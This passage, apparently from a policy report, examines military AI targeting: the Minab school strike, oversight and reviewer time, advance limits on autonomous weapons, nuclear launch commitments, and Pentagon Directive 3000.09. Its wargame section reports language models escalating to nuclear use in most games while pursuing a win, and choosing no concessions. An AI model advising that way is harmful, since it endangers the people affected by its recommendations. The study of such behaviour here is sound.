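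The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people who needed it because the relevant computer systems did not share data. The target record still described a naval facility. According to the New York Times, another reason for the neglect was that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with intelligence about foreign forces, had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles.

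The workload grew in the weeks before the war. Staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets, and some of the intelligence about them was several years old, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is not clear whether the school was one of the new entries or had been on a list from when it was part of the base.

In July, three of CNN's sources made the more serious allegation that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The platform that staff used to develop targets contained such alerts. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026), from the strongly anti-war outlet Consortium News, reports that two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings because they did not want to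 delay the target lists significantly at the start of the war.

The Los Angeles Times and CNN accounts can both be true, because staff may have missed the 2019 note about this particular site while commanders disregarded general warnings about old entries. These failures call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would get such a note to staff, but it wouldn't stop a commander from disregarding a warning. If CNN's sources are right, the problem was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the software gave a sound warning and people overrode it.

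The public has learned very little from the formal investigation. An independent inquiry began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Its findings reached US Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is a plausible reason for a long inquiry but a weaker one for publishing nothing, particularly as another of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

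In early July, more than 120 days after the strike on a school in Iran, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The accounts so far do not identify who approved the strike or what that person saw beforehand.

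### Did AI play a part in Minab?

Nobody has established whether an AI system helped to select the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said that people were responsible. The New York Times reported the same month that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but did not report a conclusion. The later accounts of old data and ignored warnings make human failure more likely, but they do not rule out that software contributed.

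That contribution could have taken several forms. Maven might have ranked the compound highly because it was recorded as a "naval facility". Claude might have summarised the file without mentioning how old it was. Staff might have listed the site by hand years earlier and used the software only to assign it a missile. Or AI might not have been used on this target at all, but the rest of the list grew so fast that people had less time to check it.

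Investigators could tell these cases apart if the system logged who or what first nominated the building, which records the software used, whether an alert appeared, and how long the approving officer spent on the file. Stanley's description of Maven as a shared workspace for hundreds of simultaneous users suggests that at least some of this information exists. If it does not, the military has a serious gap in its oversight, whatever caused the strike.

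Blaming "humans, not AI" is also too simple. People built the target list, and they also chose the software, the databases to connect to it and the number of targets to prepare for the first day. Semafor itself warned that automation can increase the number of strikes and so cause deadly errors on a larger scale.

### The hearing of September 16

Both wars came up at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

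This appears to have been the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that can hold hearings but cannot pass or amend bills. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Innovative Governance. The documents accepted for the record included Abraham's article on Lavender and a New York Times report from August about a drone that killed three Ukrainians and, according to the headline, was guided entirely by AI.

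Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, had already told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the war in Iran was new in its scale, especially the scale of AI targeting. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) by Amnesty International and its allies, apparently the statement in the hearing record, goes far beyond asking for better supervision by calling on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

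A complete halt would prevent errors like those Lavender is alleged to have made, but it would also take away tools that could find old records, spot a playground in a new image or locate a missile launcher before it fires. The witness list included no serving officer or Pentagon official who could describe how reviewers had worked in Iran, so the hearing was better suited to raising concerns than to testing them.

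### Software, data or command?

A useful test is whether each failure could have happened without AI. Minab's central error certainly could have, since a similar one happened without AI in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the planners had misidentified the building and that databases meant to prevent such a mistake did not show the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand but failed to stop the attack.

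| Reported failure | Main origin | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked people who were not militants | Software and the data behind it | Unnamed officers gave a rate of about 10%; Israel disputes their figures |
| Reviewers checked little except the target's sex | Command | Unnamed officers allege it; Israel says its rules require a full examination |
| Israel accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Policy | Unnamed officers allege it; later reporting on an October 2023 order supports them |
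| The Minab target record was out of date | Data | Officials told several news organisations; satellite images show the changes |
| A 2019 note about Minab did not reach targeting staff | Data systems | The Los Angeles Times reported it |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old intelligence | Command | CNN's unnamed sources allege it |
| AI selected the school | Unknown | Not established |

Only the first of these is clearly a failure of AI, and even in that case the army chose to use the list after its own staff had reportedly measured the errors. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong has the kind of information she needs for informed oversight. How she uses it is a policy decision, as was the number of civilians the Israeli army would accept killing, which was not set by a program.

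Before the war, the United States had also made choices that may have weakened its checks. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing civilian harm despite a legal duty to keep it, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Looking for civilians near a target was the kind of work the programme's staff did, but nobody has shown that they would have caught the error in Minab.

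AI's most likely effect in Iran was to increase the number of strikes. If the same share of target records is out of date, and reviewers catch the same share of those, ten times as many strikes will produce ten times as many mistakes. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share, because they have less time for each target. Suppose comparing a record with a recent image takes half an hour. Five analysts could check 100 targets in a ten-hour day, but 1,000 targets would take 50 analysts. An army that uses software to prepare ten times as many targets but keeps the same five analysts has in effect decided not to check most of them.

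Fifty analysts working for a day is a small effort for a campaign of this size, and they could have done the work before the first strike. Commanders had no reason to put off checking a building that could not move, even if it was worth striking a naval compound on the opening morning, before its boats could disperse.

Software could also do much of this checking. It could compare the date of every target record with the date of the last image an analyst examined, and block any record that was too old. CNN's reporting suggests that a warning alone is too easy to ignore, so an officer who wanted to strike anyway should have to record a name and a reason. This rule would delay some attacks on genuine targets, usually by a few hours for fixed buildings. The delay could be dangerous for mobile launchers, so commanders might reasonably exempt them.

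## How can leaders supervise decisions made faster than they can follow?

A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away while an officer is still checking that it is a launcher. Exempting such targets from a slow check can make sense, but then nobody reviews those decisions at the time. Commanders have to choose which decisions to slow down enough for people to follow, and find another way to control the rest.

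### The case for speed

The argument for speed is strongest in defence against missiles and drones. Suppose a base's radar detects 40 attack drones five kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, so an officer who must approve every shot has at most two and a half seconds for each drone, and less once the guns' time to turn and fire is included. If she takes longer, some drones may get through and kill the people she is protecting.

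Competition with rivals also gives armies a reason to let machines decide without human approval. If two armies have equally good sensors and weapons, and only one waits for approval, the other will often fire first. An army might want every state to keep people involved in these decisions but fear being the only one that does. There is little public evidence of how far rivals have delegated decisions to machines, though Russia's drones may have come closest to full autonomy.

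Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the argument to the whole Pentagon in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has also argued that the department used too little AI in the past.

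There is a good case for Hegseth's ranking. An army that waits for a perfect system keeps fighting with its old one, which also makes mistakes. Delay can also lead to deaths, and no inquiry counts the soldiers who would have lived if a tool had arrived sooner. Early use may also reveal faults sooner, and Hegseth wants developers to get feedback from operators within days.

### What speed is worth

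Most of the memo concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and fields AI. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. None of this requires officers to approve strikes faster. The Pentagon could adopt a new model every month and still give each reviewer 20 minutes per target, although reviewers would have only a month to learn each model's faults. But the memo also covers combat, through a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

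A single ranking of the two risks cannot suit every use. An imperfect summary of a supply report is usually better than a late one, but an imperfect target list can include a school. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the memo with a provision of the yearly defence law that requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of security. They suspect that the Pentagon will favour speed and that Congress will have to persist to get a serious assessment.

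The argument that rivals will gain an advantage by dropping human review depends on how much of the total time review takes. Suppose an army takes 30 minutes to find a target, move a drone into range and strike, including three minutes for review. A rival that dropped the review would take only 10% less time. But a three-minute review would last longer than an incoming rocket's flight. The rival's advantage is therefore large in air defence and small in most planned strikes, where skipping review may also waste weapons on the wrong targets.

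In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) accept that human involvement causes delay but argue that the delay can allow "more accurate discernment". They offer no measurements to support this, and reviewers sometimes reject more good targets than bad ones. The extra time helps only if the reviewer has something useful to check.

### How many minutes does each target get?

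If ten reviewers are on duty at all times, they have 14,400 minutes a day between them. That is 14.4 minutes per target if there are 1,000 targets a day, and less than three if there are 5,000. The actual time would be shorter, because reviewers need breaks and handovers. Staffing those ten posts all week takes 42 people working 40 hours each.

| Arrangement | Targets a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
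| Ten reviewers | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| Ten reviewers | 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| Fifty reviewers | 5,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| Ten reviewers, with software forwarding only its top 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| Ten reviewers, with targets sorted by risk | 500 high-risk and 4,500 low-risk | 20 minutes for high-risk, 59 seconds for low-risk |

During a rush, reviewers can have much less time per target than the daily average suggests. If 500 of the 1,000 targets arrive in the two hours before an attack, the ten reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each of those, even though the average for the day is still 14.4 minutes.

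Adding reviewers is the simplest remedy, but staffing fifty posts around the clock takes 210 people, all skilled enough to recognise a bad target. Limiting the number of nominations requires fewer people. A commander who decides that a proper check takes 30 minutes can cap nominations at 480 a day if ten reviewers are on duty at all times. She will lose some real targets, but she will have chosen that loss openly, and strikes will go no faster than reviewers can check them.

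Sorting targets by risk gives more review time to those where a mistake would do the most harm. But a person or program must judge the risk before the review. The target record for the school in Minab described a naval facility, so a sort that relied on the record might have given the school 59 seconds. It would be safer to sort by facts that do not depend on the target's label, such as the age of the last image and the distance to the nearest homes.

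Reviewers could also give a random sample of the low-risk targets the full 20 minutes. Checking 90 of the 4,500 would take 1,800 minutes and leave about 35 seconds for each of the others. If 1% of the targets had been wrongly labeled low-risk, and a full check always caught the error, reviewers would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 93% chance within three days. Some bad strikes could still happen before they found one.

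None of these remedies would save the base from the 40 drones. Even with one officer per drone, each would have at most 100 seconds, and the officers would have to avoid all choosing the same drone. So the commander has to do most of her supervising before the drones appear.

### Limits set in advance

Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as requiring human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" forces use a weapon. On her reading, the standard allows a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

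Suppose that a colonel is preparing automatic guns to defend the base overnight. She might set these limits:

- **Place.** The guns may fire only within three kilometres of the fence, and never towards the town to the east.
- **Time.** Permission runs from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. and lapses unless she renews it.
- **Target type.** The guns may engage objects with the size and speed of an attack drone, unless they send a friendly signal.
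- **Number.** After 20 engagements, the guns need new permission.
- **Pause.** The guns stop if a friendly aircraft enters the area or if their sensors disagree.
- **Review afterwards.** In the morning, her staff examine the recordings, including those of objects that the guns ignored.

Her rules of engagement, the orders that state when her units may use force, also apply. They might forbid firing on any aircraft with people aboard except in self-defence.

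The limit on target type is the weakest, because it works only if the software recognises the target correctly. The limits on place, time and number still hold when the software is badly wrong. Suppose the guns fire every ten seconds and the staff need five minutes to notice a fault and stop them. Without a cap, the guns could make 30 engagements in that time. At an average error rate of 5%, only one or two would be mistaken, but if the software mistakes a friendly type of drone for an enemy one, all 30 may be.

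A cap of 20 would also stop the guns halfway through a raid by 40 drones. The colonel could raise it to 60 and accept the risk of a worse accident, or keep an officer ready to renew permission within seconds. If she orders the guns to stop whenever they lose contact with the command post, an enemy who learns of the rule will jam the link. She might instead let them continue for ten minutes in a smaller area.

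The commander needs to know what else flies near the base at night, how large an attack to expect, how long her staff take to notice a fault, and what the guns do when they pause, as well as how often the guns are right. A minister who approves such limits for a whole force needs to know who can loosen them and how often commanders do so.

People who are told how reliable a weapon is may not use that information. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, asked 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to recommend rules of engagement for a new AI weapon in an imagined crisis near Taiwan. The researchers randomly varied what teams heard about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Neither significantly affected the teams' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it still gives armed forces a reason to check whether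 their own officers tighten the limits when a weapon is less reliable.

Annett and Giordano would set limits for each function of a system. Software would have more freedom to sort intelligence, while a person would have to approve the choice of target and the attack. Field supervisors could override the system, and an archive would record what both the system and the supervisors did. Under this approach, the colonel could let her guns shoot down drones on their own, since requiring approval for every attack would defeat the guns' purpose, but require an officer to decide on any strike against the drones' launch site.

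Much of this supervision is ordinary delegation. A colonel who sends out a patrol sets its area, its hours and its rules for opening fire, and hears a report when it returns. She doesn't approve each shot, and she gives an experienced sergeant more freedom than a new one.

A colonel cannot supervise weapon software exactly as he supervises a sergeant. A sergeant who finds a wedding party in the street can see that his orders no longer fit and radio for new ones. Most weapon software will stop only if somebody foresaw the problem and wrote a pause condition for it. Ten guns running the same software can also all make the same mistake at once, whereas ten sergeants will make different ones. And a good record is a weaker reason to trust software after an update than to trust a sergeant the following year. The colonel should therefore start with tight limits on the software, loosen them as reviews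 of its performance come in, and tighten them again when it changes.

### Nuclear weapons

Limiting the number of strikes and reviewing them afterwards is of little use for nuclear weapons, because a single mistaken launch could be catastrophic. Governments have been unusually willing to say that a person must make every decision to launch them.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also said the statement did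 not arise from fear that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

Both sides therefore gave up little by making the promise, and it includes no way to check that either keeps it. It is still a useful starting point for two rivals who agree on few other limits. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind.

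American law takes a similar position in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section is titled a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses a non-binding opinion, but it also declares a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section permits AI in early warning and strategic communications. A stricter Senate proposal, which would ban AI from making launch decisions, is still pending.

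Section 1638 protects human action after a president has decided, but AI could already have influenced the decision. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Software has rated the warning as 90% likely to be real and drafted three responses, all of which involve firing missiles. Only the president can order a launch, but if the software left out the option of waiting for a second radar to confirm the attack, her control may not prevent a launch in response to a false alarm.

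Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that leaders might come to follow AI advice with so little thought that the software would effectively be in charge. Human advisers also leave out options, and they can panic. Software might find a way out of a crisis that a frightened staff would miss. Whether it improves or worsens the advice a president receives depends on how it behaves in a crisis, which researchers have tried to study with wargames.

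### Language models in crisis games

Rivera and colleagues had copies of a language model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. No model significantly de-escalated over its games. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions. These models are now long out of date, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

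In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the game with one small model and tried two simple changes. Turning down the randomness of its answers reduced its escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result also means that whoever writes a few lines of instructions can greatly change the model's advice, so a leader's staff should be able to read those instructions.

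Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same Taiwan game as the human teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The models also simulated the discussion within each team. The simulated players rarely disagreed, so a general who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among her advisers would have heard few opposing views. Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

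In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. In two other cases, a random accident built into the game turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

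Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a time limit. Payne warns that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. He also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

The game's rules favoured escalation. The side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a large enough gain won the game. A person playing for points, with no real lives at stake, might also have used nuclear weapons, and Payne had no human players for comparison. His results show that these models could pursue a win ruthlessly under such rules, but not what they would advise a president who wanted to avoid a war.

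Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios, without awarding points. They varied the countries and wording and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model selected nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because his figure covers whole games of about 31 choices each. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, independently of the others, it would use them at least once in nearly half of such games. The scoring, the deadlines and the presence of an opponent may explain much of the remaining gap.

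Small changes also altered the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers matched for only 43% of questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the researchers note that some of these differences may reflect real strategy. They also cite Touchent's finding, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

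None of these studies measured whether a leader would follow the advice. Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, and their comparison could not show who chose better because they designed the game to have no best answer. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested. A more useful experiment would put experienced officials through the same crisis with advice from a model, advice from a human staff, or no advice, and compare their decisions.

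Staff who use a model in a crisis can ask it the same question five times, shuffling the options each time, and show the leader all five answers. This would take little time even in a ten-minute emergency. A president who saw three recommendations to threaten an attack and two to wait would know that the model's answers did not settle the matter.

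## What checks does the Pentagon make before and after a system is fielded?

The Pentagon has rules meant to expose faults in a system before anyone depends on it, such as a model that changes its advice when staff reorder the options. The most detailed rules apply to weapons. The January 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, what evidence they need, and who must monitor it once troops are using it.

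### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. An *autonomous* weapon selects its own targets, and it is *operator-supervised* if an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

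The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single object, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may attack some that nobody selected. The definition does not settle whether this swarm counts as autonomous, and the swarm needs approval from senior officials only if it does.

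A weapon's category also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security notes that some weapons capable of operating autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy limit their use. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify such a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without first getting it. But if a single software setting separates the two modes, an inspector may need the weapon's logs to find out whether a unit complied.

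The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. It would therefore not apply to the hacking agents that the military is trying to deploy, no matter how independently they worked.

### Two reviews for an autonomous weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Each time, two are civilians and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer.

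| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and its training show that they can |
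| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Results from those tests, and proof that engineers can quickly correct bad behaviour |
| Failures | The design limits failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and somebody is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

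Officials reviewing a design have to rely mostly on plans, but test results should be available by the time a finished weapon is reviewed. The directive sets no fixed pass mark for either review. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean removing all risk by never engaging targets. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from torpedoes to small drones, but it leaves the three officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable for each weapon.

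### One drone goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, to hunt mobile missile launchers. In the simplest version, the drone sends video to an operator, who selects a launcher, and the drone dives at it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon. The Army must still test it, train its operators and have lawyers review it, but the directive does not require senior approval.

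Crews then complain that jamming cuts the video link before they can select a target. The Army asks for a version that can search a square ten kilometres on each side for an hour and attack any launcher it recognises. This version is autonomous and needs both reviews. Giving an operator a button to call off attacks would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

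Before development starts, the officials must be satisfied that a commander can set the drone's area and time limits and that the drone will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot keep to them. They should also ask what else in the square looks like a launcher. If lorries do, the officials need to know how the drone's design and the plan for using it protect lorry drivers.

A manufacturer might instead build the autonomous drone with its own money and then offer it to the Army. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will "develop and then field", which implies that a finished product needs only the review before fielding. If so, the officials would first see the design when it was most expensive to change.

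For the second review, testers have to show how often the drone attacks the wrong thing. Suppose the officials will accept a wrong attack on no more than 1% of the lorries it examines. Even a perfect test record proves little if it is short, because a drone with a 1% error rate will often get through 50 encounters without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers who see no errors need *n* encounters, where:

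(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 1%, *n* is 299. If the drone makes one mistake, testers need 473 encounters to reach the same confidence. To make the claim separately for desert, forest and town, they would need 299 encounters without a mistake in each, or 897 in all. Simulation can supply many of these encounters, but only if the simulated lorries look to the drone as real ones would.

The officials might also decide that 1% is too high. At that rate, a drone that examined 50 lorries in its hour would have about a 39% chance of attacking at least one. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 encounters without an attack, so a stricter standard requires much more testing even when the weapon meets it easily.

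After the Army fields the drone, it has to keep checking whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more tests. Suppose engineers later retrain the software to recognise a new type of launcher. The drone needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving the drone from empty desert to a town would probably require a new review, and fixing a minor fault would not. Many updates will be harder to classify, and the Army makes the first judgment about whether its own weapon needs a review. A working group of officials can advise, but only if the Army asks.

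### Exemptions and urgent need

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Both kinds may target only objects, not people. The final exemption covers non-lethal ways of disabling equipment without physically striking it, probably including many jammers.

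The automatic guns that a colonel set to protect her base overnight would qualify for the exemption from senior officials' review. An exempt weapon must still pass realistic tests. There is a good case for exempting these guns, since armed forces have used them for decades and most of their targets carry nobody. But Patriot, another defensive system, also fits the exemption's description, and it killed three airmen in 2003 because it mistook their jets for missiles.

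In cases of "urgent military need", any of the under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. If launchers were killing American troops every week, delaying a drone that could find them for months might lead to more deaths than the review prevented. The directive's separate requirements for testing, training and legal review still apply after a waiver. However, the directive does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require the officials to review the weapon later, although Congress has required the Pentagon to report waivers to it. Weapons are also most likely to meet untested conditions in war. A waiver that expired after 90 days unless the officials had finished their review would preserve most of the time saved.

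The public does not know how many weapons have gone through senior review. Just Security found no reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and interprets the directive as not currently authorising any. That is right only in that each such weapon needs approval first, so the drone in this example could still enter service with three signatures.

### Software that only proposes targets

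The Maven Smart System can influence thousands of strikes, but it does not have to go through either review. The directive applies only to weapons, and Maven proposes targets for people to approve.

Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want the Pentagon to change this for software that selects targets. They point out that a system counts as an autonomous weapon based on what it does, not on whether it has wings or explosives, so reviewing only the drone would miss the software that chose the target.

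Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, illustrates the change. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and developers later added live video, AI analysis and tools to keep drones out of each other's way. It now also draws on satellites, acoustic detectors and civilian reports sent through chatbots. Nobody would have reviewed the original map as a weapon, and software that grows one application at a time could start to direct attacks without reaching an obvious point for a review.

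Bondar and Mande propose that the directive cover any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself. But they also write that it would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That far larger group could include a program that summarises intelligence reports.

Just Security is more cautious than CSIS, arguing that the directive's definitions should be tightened rather than overhauled. Like CSIS, it says that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps do not fit clearly into the present categories. It calls on the Pentagon to say where they belong.

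The practical objections to reviewing all targeting software as an autonomous weapon are stronger. Three senior officials can examine a new drone every few years, but Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their release. If every substantial update needed the officials' approval, they would either sign without reading or delay improvements, including fixes to dangerous faults. The review would also apply some unsuitable criteria, such as limits on flight time and area, which mean little for software on a server.

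The Pentagon could solve much of the problem with an existing category. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system can include software that points out possible targets to an operator and ranks selected ones. If the Pentagon treated Maven as part of such a system, Maven would not need the three signatures, but it would still have to meet the directive's requirements for realistic tests, understandable controls, trained operators and legal review. The full senior review could then apply to software that orders attacks without a person's decision.

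Today, the Pentagon buys such software under its ordinary acquisition rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tested those rules on an imaginary system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The study applied the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and graded the official guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. It also put a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the rules.

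Only testing was graded "explicit", and only because the Pentagon's digital and AI office had published extra guidance, which a busy programme office might overlook. Human oversight was graded "partial". The guidance covers accountability and limits on a system's intended use, but sets no checkpoint where a programme must show that people can supervise the system and no standard criteria for judging whether they can. The rules for keeping records were also incomplete, so if a system made a wrong recommendation, a programme office might be unable to tell whether someone had hacked the code, poisoned the training data or tampered with the model.

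Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing pathway and making clearer what programmes must include in the documents they already have to write. One analyst did all the grading for their study, which examined rules rather than practice, so a good programme office may do much more than the rules require. But other offices may not learn from it. GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked.

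### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. The White House organised it around four aims. *Adoption* means giving national-security staff wide access to advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means adjusting commercial and open-source AI to government work. *Assurance* means testing systems and keeping them reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. *Accountability* concerns the constitutional and legal limits on using AI against Americans.

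The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. Officials had 90 days to produce a policy for AI in national-security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range. A joint strategy for managing AI risks, the testing methods, and the curriculum were due within 120 days. Trump also told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

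The order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days set a deadline of September 3. The order requires Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to account for rapid changes in AI and to respect the chain of command. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's central standard, so Hegseth could strengthen, keep or drop that standard and still comply with the order's wording.

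The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. The update may be late, or officials may have issued it without releasing it publicly. The classified annex could also contain rules on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition is therefore still the latest public text, and nobody outside the government can say how its successor treats targeting software.

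Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive. That would be a large change, since the Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 edition. Yearly reviews should help officials keep up with AI, but a weapon can take five years to develop, so the rules might change between its first and second reviews. The Pentagon could avoid most of this trouble by changing the directive only when there is a good reason.

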